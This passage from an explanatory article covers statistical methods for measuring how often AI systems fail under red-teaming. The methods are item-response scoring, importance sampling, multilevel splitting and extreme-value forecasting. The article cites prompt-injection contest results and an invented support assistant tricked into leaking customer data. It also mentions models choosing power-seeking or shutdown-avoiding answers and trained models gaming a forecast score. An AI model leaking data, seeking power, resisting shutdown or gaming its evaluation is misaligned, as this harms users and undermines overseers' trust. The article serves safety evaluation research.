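Chouldechova and colleagues don't claim that all comparisons fail, and their conditions can be met by design. Stanford AIMS Lab proposes treating red-teaming like an exam. The testers write down in advance which kinds of attack to cover, how hard the attacks should be, and what counts as failure. They then build a bank of attacks and try them on many models. A statistical model from educational testing estimates a strength *b* for each attack and a robustness *θ* for each AI model, with

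probability of resisting = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *k* is how sharply the attack separates robust models from weak ones. A model whose robustness equals the attack's strength resists half the time. Because all the attacks sit on one scale, testers can compare two models that faced different attacks from the bank.

Contests offer a rougher kind of standardisation. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* argues that the overall success rate still helps to compare models, even though every model failed. A later contest tested whether people could hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the emails, documents or code that the agents read. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences in who attacked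 which model and how long they persisted may explain some of this seventeenfold gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

Researchers can also fix the amount of computation a search uses. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) compare attacks that use the same amount of computation, whether to improve the prompt or to draw more answers. Drawing more answers raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation. It could also change which models looked safest, so a ranking under one attack may not hold under another, even when both use the same amount of computation.

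Another weakness of a fixed prompt bank is that attackers don't restrict themselves to it. Kimi looked nearly flawless on Zhang and colleagues' fixed prompts and much worse when a model adapted them. Developers can also train on a bank once it is public. Fixed goals and budgets therefore support a claim like "these attackers, with this much effort, broke model A more easily than model B". That helps a company choose between the two, but it doesn't show which fails more often for ordinary users.

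Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which the rates do reflect real use. The goals in this case are the harmful requests that users send to a deployed system. A tester who draws those requests at random from the system's records is randomly sampling one part of its traffic.

### The lower bound from a found failure

A found failure does allow one statement about frequency. The failure rate is a sum over all inputs, and no term in it is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term:

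failure rate ≥ *P(x)* × *e(x)* for any input *x*.

If the support assistant's bad prompt appears in one of every ten million conversations and causes a disclosure 30% of the time, the failure rate is at least 3 in 100 million, or about one disclosure a month. The true rate could be much higher, because other prompts may cause disclosures too, and searches often miss them. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and don't explore the rest.

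The auditor knows neither number exactly. If the prompt appeared once in the records of ten million conversations, its true frequency could plausibly be as low as one in 195 million. Multiplying that by 22%, the lower limit for the elicitation probability, reduces the lower bound on the failure rate to about one in a billion. If the prompt never appeared in the records, the auditor can say only that the failure rate is above zero.

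The bound is usually tiny because an expert's prompt is often long and odd, and ordinary customers almost never type that exact text. The auditor can raise the bound by adding up the terms for different prompts that cause a failure, or by looking for failures that customers are likely to encounter.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has worked on adversarial search. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page summarises this work, describing AI models that learn to write realistic prompts and a "propensity bound", a lower bound on how often a model's responses meet a stated description. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher explains that very rare behaviours give a search almost no successes to learn from, and that the bound provides a smoother score to guide the search. The bound concerns only the model's responses, so the auditor still has to estimate how often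 people write such prompts.

A tiny lower bound can also go out of date quickly. Suppose someone posts the attack prompt for the support assistant online, and the prompt starts to appear in one of every 10,000 conversations. The bound rises a thousandfold, to 30 disclosures a day, although the assistant has not changed. A published attack may also work well beyond its original target. In the contest on hidden instructions, the organisers found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several families of models.

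## Importance sampling: searching and still getting a rate

A computer program, unlike a human expert, can draw test cases from a distribution the auditor has written down. The auditor can then aim the program at inputs that are likely to cause failures and still estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Importance sampling finds failures, but its purpose is to measure their probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that any red-teaming method can serve as the search, as long as the tester can compute how much more or less likely each case is in the search than in ordinary use. The search must also have some chance of reaching every way the system can fail.

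### Reweighting the draws

The importance weight of a test case *x* is *w(x)* = *P(x)* / *Q(x)*, its probability in ordinary use divided by its probability under the search. After *n* independent draws from the search,

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *w(xᵢ)* × *f(xᵢ)*, summed over the draws,

where *f(xᵢ)* is 1 if draw *i* failed and 0 if it didn't.

The search draws case *x* with probability *Q(x)* and, if the case fails, adds *P(x)* / *Q(x)* to the sum. On average, *x* contributes *Q(x)* × *P(x)* / *Q(x)* = *P(x)* per draw, whatever *Q* is. Over all failing cases, these contributions add up to the failure rate in ordinary use. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true rate. If the system's answers vary, each input contributes *P(x)* × *e(x)* instead, and the estimate is still unbiased. The argument requires only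 that *Q(x)* be above zero for every case that can fail.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the support assistant's conversations concerns an order shared by two customers, and that the assistant discloses data in 1% of these conversations and in no others, so the true failure rate is one in a million. The auditor separates last month's shared-order conversations from the rest and replays 1,000 drawn at random from each group. Shared-order conversations make up 0.01% of ordinary use but 50% of the test, so each gets a weight of 0.01% / 50%, or 0.0002. If ten of the shared-order conversations fail, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or one in a million. An ordinary random sample of 2,000 conversations would have had a 0.2% chance of containing any disclosure.

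The other conversations each have a weight of about 2. A single disclosure among them would have raised the estimate to about one in 1,000. A single false alarm by the judge would have had the same effect, so any flagged conversation with a large weight is worth rereading.

### Uneven weights

The ideal search would produce nothing but failures, in the same proportions as ordinary use. Every draw would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate itself, and one draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this search without already knowing the rate, but testers can try to get close to it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express the remaining error in a formula. If a share *r* of the search's draws fail, then

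(relative standard error)² = [(1 − *r*) / *r* + *D* / *r*] / *n*,

where *D* measures how far the search distorts the proportions of the different failures. It is zero if the search makes every failure more probable by the same factor.

The failure rate doesn't appear in this formula. If 10% of draws fail and *D* is zero, 1,000 draws give a relative error of about 9.5%, whether the true rate is one in 1,000 or one in a billion. For a rate of one in a billion, ordinary random sampling would need about 100 billion draws to reach a similar relative error.

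If *D* is large, importance sampling can be worse than useless. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, tells students that it can turn an intractable problem into an easy one but can also give infinite variance. The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size,

(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative. Testers often compute it for the failures alone. If 100 failures have equal weights, it is 100. If one of them weighs 1,000 times as much as each of the other 99, it is about 1.2, because that one draw almost entirely determines the result.

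Long outputs make uneven weights more likely. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the weight of an answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the search model's probabilities are too low by a factor of 1.1 at every token, the weight is about 117 after 50 tokens and about 5 × 10²⁰ after 500. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), a review of the field, reports that the number of draws required can grow exponentially with the divergence between the two distributions. It also describes capping the largest weights as a remedy. Capping makes the estimate steadier but can only lower it, and an estimate that is too low is usually the worse error for an auditor.

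### When the search misses a failure

An auditor who sees a low effective sample size knows the estimate may be unreliable, but importance sampling can also be badly wrong without any such warning. In another invented example, a system can fail in two ways, A and B, and the search is good at producing A but almost never produces B.

| Failure | True probability | Probability per search draw | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 draws |
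|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 0.000001 | 100 |
| B | 9 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.9 | 0.001 |

The true failure rate is one in a million. In 1,000 draws, the auditor will probably see about 100 cases of A and none of B, so the estimate is 100 × 0.000001 / 1,000, or one in ten million. This is ten times too low, but nothing looks wrong because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 100, and the apparent error is about 10%. If the auditor runs the whole test ten times, there is a 99% chance that B never appears.

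The estimate is still unbiased. About one test in 1,000 will include a case of B, and the estimate from that test will be roughly 900 times too high. Those rare overestimates bring the average up to the true rate, but that doesn't help an auditor who runs the test once.

This problem is well known in rare-event simulation. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) analyzes a case with two failure regions where the search targets only one. The estimate settles on a value that can be far too low, while the measured error looks small. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns that users can make a big mistake this way without knowing it. The danger is greatest for black-box systems, because the tester can't examine their inner workings to find all the failure regions.

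More sophisticated checks have the same weakness if they rely on the same draws. Many testers estimate the variance from their draws and stop once it is small. In *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that testers who follow this rule will probably stop by a sample size that depends only on their chosen tolerance, however poorly the search matches the target. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that the effective sample size can stay high even when the search misses whole kinds of failure.

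Mixing ordinary draws into the search gives every possible failure some chance of being drawn. But it wouldn't have exposed B, which would still appear only about once in a million draws if half of them came from ordinary use. Several searches built in different ways have a better chance of exposing such a failure, though they may all miss the same one. It seems safest to read the result as the rate of the failures that the search can find. The overall rate is at least that high and could be much higher.

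### Measuring over random prompts

Researchers have mostly applied importance sampling to one source of randomness at a time, either varying the prompt while keeping the model's response to each prompt fixed, or varying the response to a fixed prompt.

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, varied the prompt. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial kinds of input, such as random English words or fragments of computer code. They drew each token of the input independently, so the probability of any input was easy to compute. The model always chose its most probable next token, and a "failure" meant choosing a particular target token. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then picked 256 targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and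 allowed each method only 65,536 model calls per target.

One of the two importance sampling methods raised the probability of input tokens that seemed to push the model towards the target. The other adapted an existing program for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. It changed one token at a time and tracked how probable the resulting inputs were. Both methods beat ordinary sampling. The simpler one did better on the smaller models and the adapted jailbreak program on the larger ones, perhaps because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

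Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability without finding any failures. Their best method for this split the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) into two parts, then recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so *n* inputs gave *n*² combinations. It was less accurate than importance sampling, but searching for failures doesn't work in some cases. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input (a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse), finding an input that gives a particular code would be hopeless, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

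### Measuring over answers to one prompt

Angell and colleagues, who sampled 10,000 answers to each harmful request and found many low elicitation probabilities, also looked for a way to measure these probabilities with less compute. Their search model is a less safe version of the model under test. To make it, they take the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and add a multiple of it while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more common. Other settings control how much of the original model to mix back in and when to switch back to it completely, which keeps the importance weights from varying too much. A program tunes these settings on a tenth of the requests.

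The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, on two models and 20 leading but harmless prompts for each behaviour.

The evidence is weaker for rarer failures. A probability of one in 10,000 produces on average only one harmful answer in 10,000 answers, so the reference values themselves are rough. The comparison also leaves out requests that drew no harmful answer in the reference sample, which would be about 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B.

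Angell and colleagues then had an AI model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Small changes in wording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was five in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. The first estimate is far too small to check by ordinary sampling, and it could be low because the search missed most of the harmful answers. The high estimates are more credible, because ordinary sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings drew harmful answers sooner. Either way, an estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk when the next user asks the same thing in different words.

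Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events. They used 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). They trained a small set of extra weights to make each event more common, instead of adding a fixed quantity to the activations. A penalty kept the altered model's token probabilities close to the original's, and it got stronger when the effective sample size fell too low.

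In most tests, the event was the appearance of a particular token in a continuation of up to 50 tokens. None of the events were real safety failures. Yang and colleagues chose token events because they could check the estimates against accurate reference values. At every step, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, including those it doesn't choose. Adding up the target's probability at each step until it appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, and continuations in which the target never appears also contribute to it. This made the reference values accurate to within about 1.5%, even for the rarest events.

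The table shows how many samples GPT-2 Small needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The last column also accounts for training the search model.

| Event | Probability | Ordinary samples | Importance samples | Computing cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 50 (average of ten events) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
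| "the", "was" and "connect", in that order, within 10 | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in any order, within 10 | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was" and "and", in any order, within 10 | 6.6 in 1,000 | 455 | 256 | None (about 146 times dearer) |

Importance sampling was worthwhile only for rare events, because training a search model takes far more compute than drawing a few hundred ordinary samples. Its advantage also shrank when the event could happen in more varied ways. This suggests it may help less with real failures such as leaking a customer's data, which can happen through many different sentences.

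The tests were also easier than real cases because the search model was trained with a signal closely tied to the event, the probability of the target token. For a real failure, such as an AI agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, a tester would have to find a substitute signal. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary step, like issuing the delete command. If the substitute doesn't cover some way of failing, the penalty can't correct for this, and the estimate may omit that failure without any sign that it is missing.

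### Reaching a failure in stages

Multilevel splitting avoids weights by breaking one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose the support assistant searches for the wrong customer in one conversation in 100, opens that customer's record after one in 100 of those searches, and reads out one in 100 of those records. Each share is easy to measure by itself, and multiplying the three gives a disclosure rate of one in a million.

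In the adaptive version, a program scores many random cases by how close they come to failing. It discards the lowest-scoring cases, copies the rest, and alters the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the cut-off. It repeats this until the cases fail, then estimates the failure rate by multiplying together the fractions that survived each round. Webb and colleagues applied this method to image-recognition models in 2019. If the program discards the early stages of failure B because they score low, it will underestimate the rate, just as importance sampling does.

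Splitting is harder to use on text. It needs a score that rises gradually as a case gets closer to failure, but a judge often gives only a yes or no. The copies also have to change in small steps, but changing one word can alter the meaning completely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore applies splitting to the model's activations, which can change by tiny amounts, but some of the activations reached this way may not correspond to any possible text.

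Parulekar and Liu tested this on Wu and Hilton's models and inputs. For the rarest targets, the two importance sampling methods often found no triggering inputs, so they estimated the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula doesn't work for zeros, so they had adjusted each method's estimates with a correction fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that an auditor would never have the true probabilities. Their own scoring formula works for zeros and lets the user choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

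That decision changed which method performed best. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting beat Wu and Hilton's recombination method on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. Some of the differences for the rarest targets may come from noise in the reference values, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

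A common scoring rule, relative squared error, favours estimates that are too low. Yang and colleagues note that the penalty is 81 for an estimate ten times too high but only 1 for an estimate of zero. For one token with a probability of about one in ten billion, their estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet their improvement over ordinary sampling, measured by this rule, was larger than for any other token. An auditor who reads that a method is accurate should find out how its developers scored underestimates.

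### What the auditor needs

To reweight a model's answers, the auditor needs the original model's probability for every token of every sampled answer. These probabilities must be computed with the real product's settings, because making a model's word choice more or less random changes the probability of every answer. The auditor usually also needs the model's weights to build the altered copy used for the search. Angell and colleagues hope that future methods will need only the token probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's answer. None of these methods can work with an interface that returns only text.

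Estimating a failure rate across users also requires a defined distribution of prompts. Wu and Hilton could compute the probability of every input because they defined the distribution themselves, but no one has a formula for the probability of what customers type. Angell and colleagues list a realistic model of ordinary users as future work. Estimating a rate for longer conversations would also require a model of how users respond to each answer.

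An auditor can draw prompts at random from the company's records and use importance sampling only for the answers. The prompts then need no weights. This works well when the failure is a rare answer to ordinary prompts, but a sample of 3,000 prompts has only a 0.3% chance of including a bad prompt that arrives once in a million uses.

To find such an input, the auditor has to test some kinds of prompt more often than they occur, as in the example of the shared orders. The auditor needs the company's records and a copy of the assistant to run, but not token probabilities or model weights. The auditor also has to guess correctly which kinds of conversation are risky. If the failures are in other kinds of conversation, the 1,000 clean conversations sampled from the rest of the records rule out only failure rates above about 0.3% among those.

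## Extrapolating from a small sample to deployment scale

A random sample too small to contain a rare failure can still show how close the system came to one. Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions without failing. The riskiest question has an elicitation probability, or chance of causing a failure, of one in a billion for the first assistant and one in ten for the second. Their failure counts are the same, but an auditor who measures the elicitation probability of each question can see that the second assistant is more dangerous.

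In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used this idea to forecast failures across up to 900 times as many queries as they had tested.

### Fitting a line to the ten riskiest inputs

The auditor draws *m* inputs from the distribution expected in use and samples the model repeatedly on each one to measure its elicitation probability *p*. If the failure is one particular sentence, the auditor can instead compute the model's probability of writing it, which takes much less compute.

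The next step is to convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).

Riskier inputs have higher scores. A probability of one in 10,000 gives a score of −2.22, and one in 1,000 gives −1.93. Every possible score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast made on this scale can't exceed 100%.

The auditor then ranks the inputs by score and fits a straight line to the ten highest:

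ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *S* is the share of inputs that score above ψ. For the *i*-th highest of *m* scores, this share is roughly *i*/(*m* + 1). To forecast the score that only one input in *n* exceeds, the auditor sets *S* to 1/*n* and solves for ψ:

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

(The paper has a minus sign before *b* here, which doesn't follow from its previous line.) Converting back to a probability gives *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

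Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives the reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel pattern by analogy with training, where a model's error shrinks as a power of the computation spent. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so they guess that it follows a similar law. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't prove that the line is right.

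*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that estimators of this kind use only the few most extreme observations. Here, a sample of 1,000 inputs provides just ten points for fitting the line.

### An invented extrapolation

Suppose the support assistant's auditor draws 1,000 conversations at random and replays the last step of each many times. In the ten riskiest conversations, the chance that the assistant discloses another customer's data ranges from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Had the auditor sampled only one answer per conversation, they would very probably have seen no disclosures. The fitted line has *a* = −8.0 and *b* = −22.4.

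| Share of conversations | Elicitation probability they exceed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 11% | Forecast |

In a typical day of a million conversations, the riskiest one would have about a 5% chance of causing a disclosure. If the extrapolation holds, the riskiest 1% of conversations would together cause about five disclosures a day. Finding no disclosures in a sample of 1,000 conversations, with one answer each, would rule out only rates above about 3,000 disclosures a day.

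The forecast is sensitive to the slope. In the table, the logarithm of the probability shrinks to 75% of its previous value with each tenfold step. If it shrank to 65% or 85% instead, the forecast for one conversation in a million would be 15% or 1.4%, respectively. A slope estimated from ten points can easily be that uncertain.

Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 also takes tens of thousands of answers. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on inputs that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. Importance sampling could also help, and Parulekar and Liu propose using the estimates from their splitting method in the forecast. The judge must be very accurate, because if it wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000, all ten conversations would appear to have a failure probability of at least 0.1%.

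### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. In the example, it is about 5% for a day's conversations.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, it is about one in 6.6 million in the example, or roughly one conversation a week.
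- **Aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one failure when the system answers each of *n* queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*), which is over 99% for a day in the example.

These three measures can differ for the two systems described earlier, which both fail once in a million uses, one always on a rare bad input and the other at random. Over ten million uses, both have an aggregate risk of almost 100%. But the worst-query risk is almost certainly 100% for the system with the bad input and only one in a million for the other. With a threshold of 10%, the behaviour frequency is one in a million for the first system and zero for the second. Aggregate risk therefore suits failures in ordinary use, while the other two measures are more informative about what someone could do by repeating a bad query.

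### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers split these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They forecast the worst-query risk in each deployment set and compared each forecast with the measured value. The models under test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, before their training as assistants. All are from 2024 and now several generations old.

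The researchers compared their line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so relies mostly on typical queries. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The tests differ somewhat between rows, so only the two methods within a row are comparable.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal baseline |
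|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. The line's average error fell from about 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline barely improved.

The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues also report 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were very wrong. If 72% missed by at most one order of magnitude, the rest missed by an average of at least 3.4, or a factor of about 2,500. An auditor with a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

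Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. Angell and colleagues criticise this shortcut and apply the same theory to their own estimates of harmful answers. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with repeated sampling, drawing 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the riskiest query in the sample would remain the riskiest. The error was probably smaller because the probabilities in this test were higher. A sample of 500 answers is too small to measure a probability of one in a million.

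They also tested ordinary-looking uses by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions and asking multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 points against 18, when no instructions in the evaluation set had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a forecast is most useful.

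The deployment sets were all far smaller than real deployments. The researchers limited their size so that they could measure the true answers. Extending the line from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they tested.

### When the line bends

Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. But in summer many lakes have a warm upper layer with a sudden drop in temperature beneath it, which measurements from the upper layer alone would miss. The forecast has the same problem if the ten riskiest inputs aren't yet in the extreme tail. In a sample of 100, those ten make up the riskiest tenth of the sample.

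The main later test suggests this happens in practice. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and 11 openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models weren't consistently better or worse.

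These results make the method look somewhat worse than it is. The evaluation sets had only 44 prompts, so the ten highest made up almost a quarter of the sample, and the reported factors come from the least favourable size for each model. With 5,000 prompts from the same collection, the average forecast was too high for four of five risk scores, including one for offensive first words. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some scores were approaching a ceiling, which would make a straight line overshoot, but their further checks were inconclusive.

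They also show mathematically that a line through ten points tends to forecast too high even when the tail is perfectly straight, because the usual formula for the shares, *i*/(*m* + 1), makes the line too steep on average. This may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The bias isn't a reliable safety margin, because its size varies and a bend in the tail can outweigh it.

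### Different users and missing kinds of input

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they didn't test what happens otherwise. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their extreme tails, so even a tiny difference can make the forecast badly wrong. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret. The squared forecast error more than quadrupled when the evaluation prompts came only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts came from the others.

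Adaptive attackers violate this assumption. The simulated attackers in the 2025 study wrote each query without seeing how the model had answered earlier ones. A real attacker can learn from each refusal, so their thousandth attempt comes from a different distribution than their first. A forecast for 100,000 independent attempts therefore doesn't put an upper limit on what an expert can achieve in 100 adaptive ones.

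The forecast can also fail if the sample happens to lack a rare kind of input, even when users and attackers behave as expected. In the support assistant example, suppose the red-team expert's prompt, which works 30% of the time, appears in one of every 10,000 conversations. A sample of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing it. The auditor would then fit the same line as before and forecast about five disclosures a day from the riskiest conversations, when the true number is about 35. The ten points could still fit the line perfectly, because they all come from the common kind of conversation.

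Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method can solve this if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones. They propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate. This training cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment and 14-fold for a program that navigates a grid with traps. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut it three- to fourfold.

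The training needs examples of the rare inputs, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. The model may also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. In early runs on the toxic prompts, the forecasts improved but the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore don't count those runs as successes and recommend checking trained models with measurements that weren't used in training.

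### Forecasting compared with searching

Jones and colleagues compare forecasting with optimising for failures, for example by searching for a prompt that triggers one or retraining the model to misbehave. They point out that optimisation can produce false alarms, because it may find a failure too rare to occur in use. It can also miss real failures if it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before finding the worst input. Forecasting depends on the sample being representative and the tail of the distribution continuing as expected. They suggest weighing these assumptions against each other when deciding whether to release a model.

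This seems right because the two methods can fail for different reasons. An expert might find the support assistant's bad prompt even though the random sample missed it. The forecast can pick up thousands of slightly risky conversations that no expert would bother to report.

Forecasts can also help plan a search. Jones and colleagues considered a red team that could use either a cheap model to write many attacks or an expensive model to write fewer but better ones. Their forecasts, based on small trials of both, correctly predicted the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was usually better. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

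Some testers avoid extrapolation by moving towards the tail in stages, as in multilevel splitting. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* reports doing this with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs only a model's text responses, and the paper applies it to newer commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For these two models, the failure was an excessively long answer, which suits a staged method because length increases gradually. The prompts were random numbers converted into text, so, according to the paper, its probabilities don't estimate how often the failure occurs in deployment.

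A company can keep updating a forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and refitting the line as more queries arrive. The company could then see the risk rising before a failure occurs, and the forecast would depend less on guesses about how people will use the system.

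## What it means when a search finds nothing

Three of the four campaigns against the support assistant found nothing, and the fourth found a prompt that makes it disclose another customer's data. If the fourth had also found nothing, the auditor would not know whether the assistant had no such weakness or four experts had missed it. To judge which was more likely, the auditor would need to know the campaigns' detection power, which is the probability that a campaign like these finds the weakness when it exists.

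### How far four clean campaigns move the odds

The auditor compares two possibilities. Either the assistant is unsafe, meaning that some prompt makes it disclose data at least one time in ten, or it is acceptable, meaning that no prompt does. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one campaign reports a failure in an unsafe assistant, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports one in an acceptable assistant. If *n* independent campaigns all find nothing, the odds that the assistant is unsafe are multiplied by

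[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

This is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a clean result if the assistant is unsafe divided by the probability of a clean result if it is acceptable. Kaur uses it to weigh clean results from any kind of search.

Suppose the experts check every apparent disclosure against the company's customer records, so they never raise a false alarm and *q*₀ is zero. The table shows how much evidence four clean campaigns then provide.

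| Detection power of one campaign (*q*₁) | Fall in the odds of "unsafe" after four clean campaigns | Chance of "unsafe" if it was 50% before | Clean campaigns needed for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000-fold | 0.01% | 2 |
| 50% | 16-fold | 6% | 7 |
| 10% | 1.5-fold | 40% | 44 |
| 1% | 1.04-fold | 49% | 459 |

A report that four expert campaigns found no disclosures could be strong evidence of safety or almost none, depending on how likely the campaigns were to find a disclosure if one was possible. That likelihood varies with the kind of failure and the effort allowed. An expert might nearly always find a disclosure that a blunt request triggers, but rarely find one that takes 20 careful steps.

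False alarms make a clean result less convincing when the auditor can't filter them out. In Kaur's invented example, a search reports a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so one campaign that reports no failure cuts the odds that the system is unsafe ninefold. If the search instead reported a failure in 85% of acceptable systems, even five clean campaigns would cut those odds only about 7.6-fold. A high attack success rate against unsafe systems is therefore not enough to show that a clean result is strong evidence of safety.

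In practice, the auditor won't know the detection power exactly, and using a single average value exaggerates the evidence. Suppose the power is equally likely to be 90% or 10% for all four campaigns, depending on whether the weakness is a kind the experts know. The average is 50%, which would imply a 16-fold fall in the odds. But the chance that all four campaigns miss is the average of 0.1⁴ and 0.9⁴, or about 33%, so the odds fall only threefold. Most of the remaining risk comes from weaknesses that all four experts are bad at finding, and hiring a fifth expert with the same training would do little to reduce that risk.

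### Why a campaign counts as one trial

A ten-hour campaign is one trial, even if it includes hundreds of prompts. Kaur says the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the formula in their own favour is to count each prompt as a trial. The prompts all depend on what one expert thinks of, so if the right idea hasn't occurred to them in 99 prompts, the hundredth is unlikely to be an independent chance of finding a failure.

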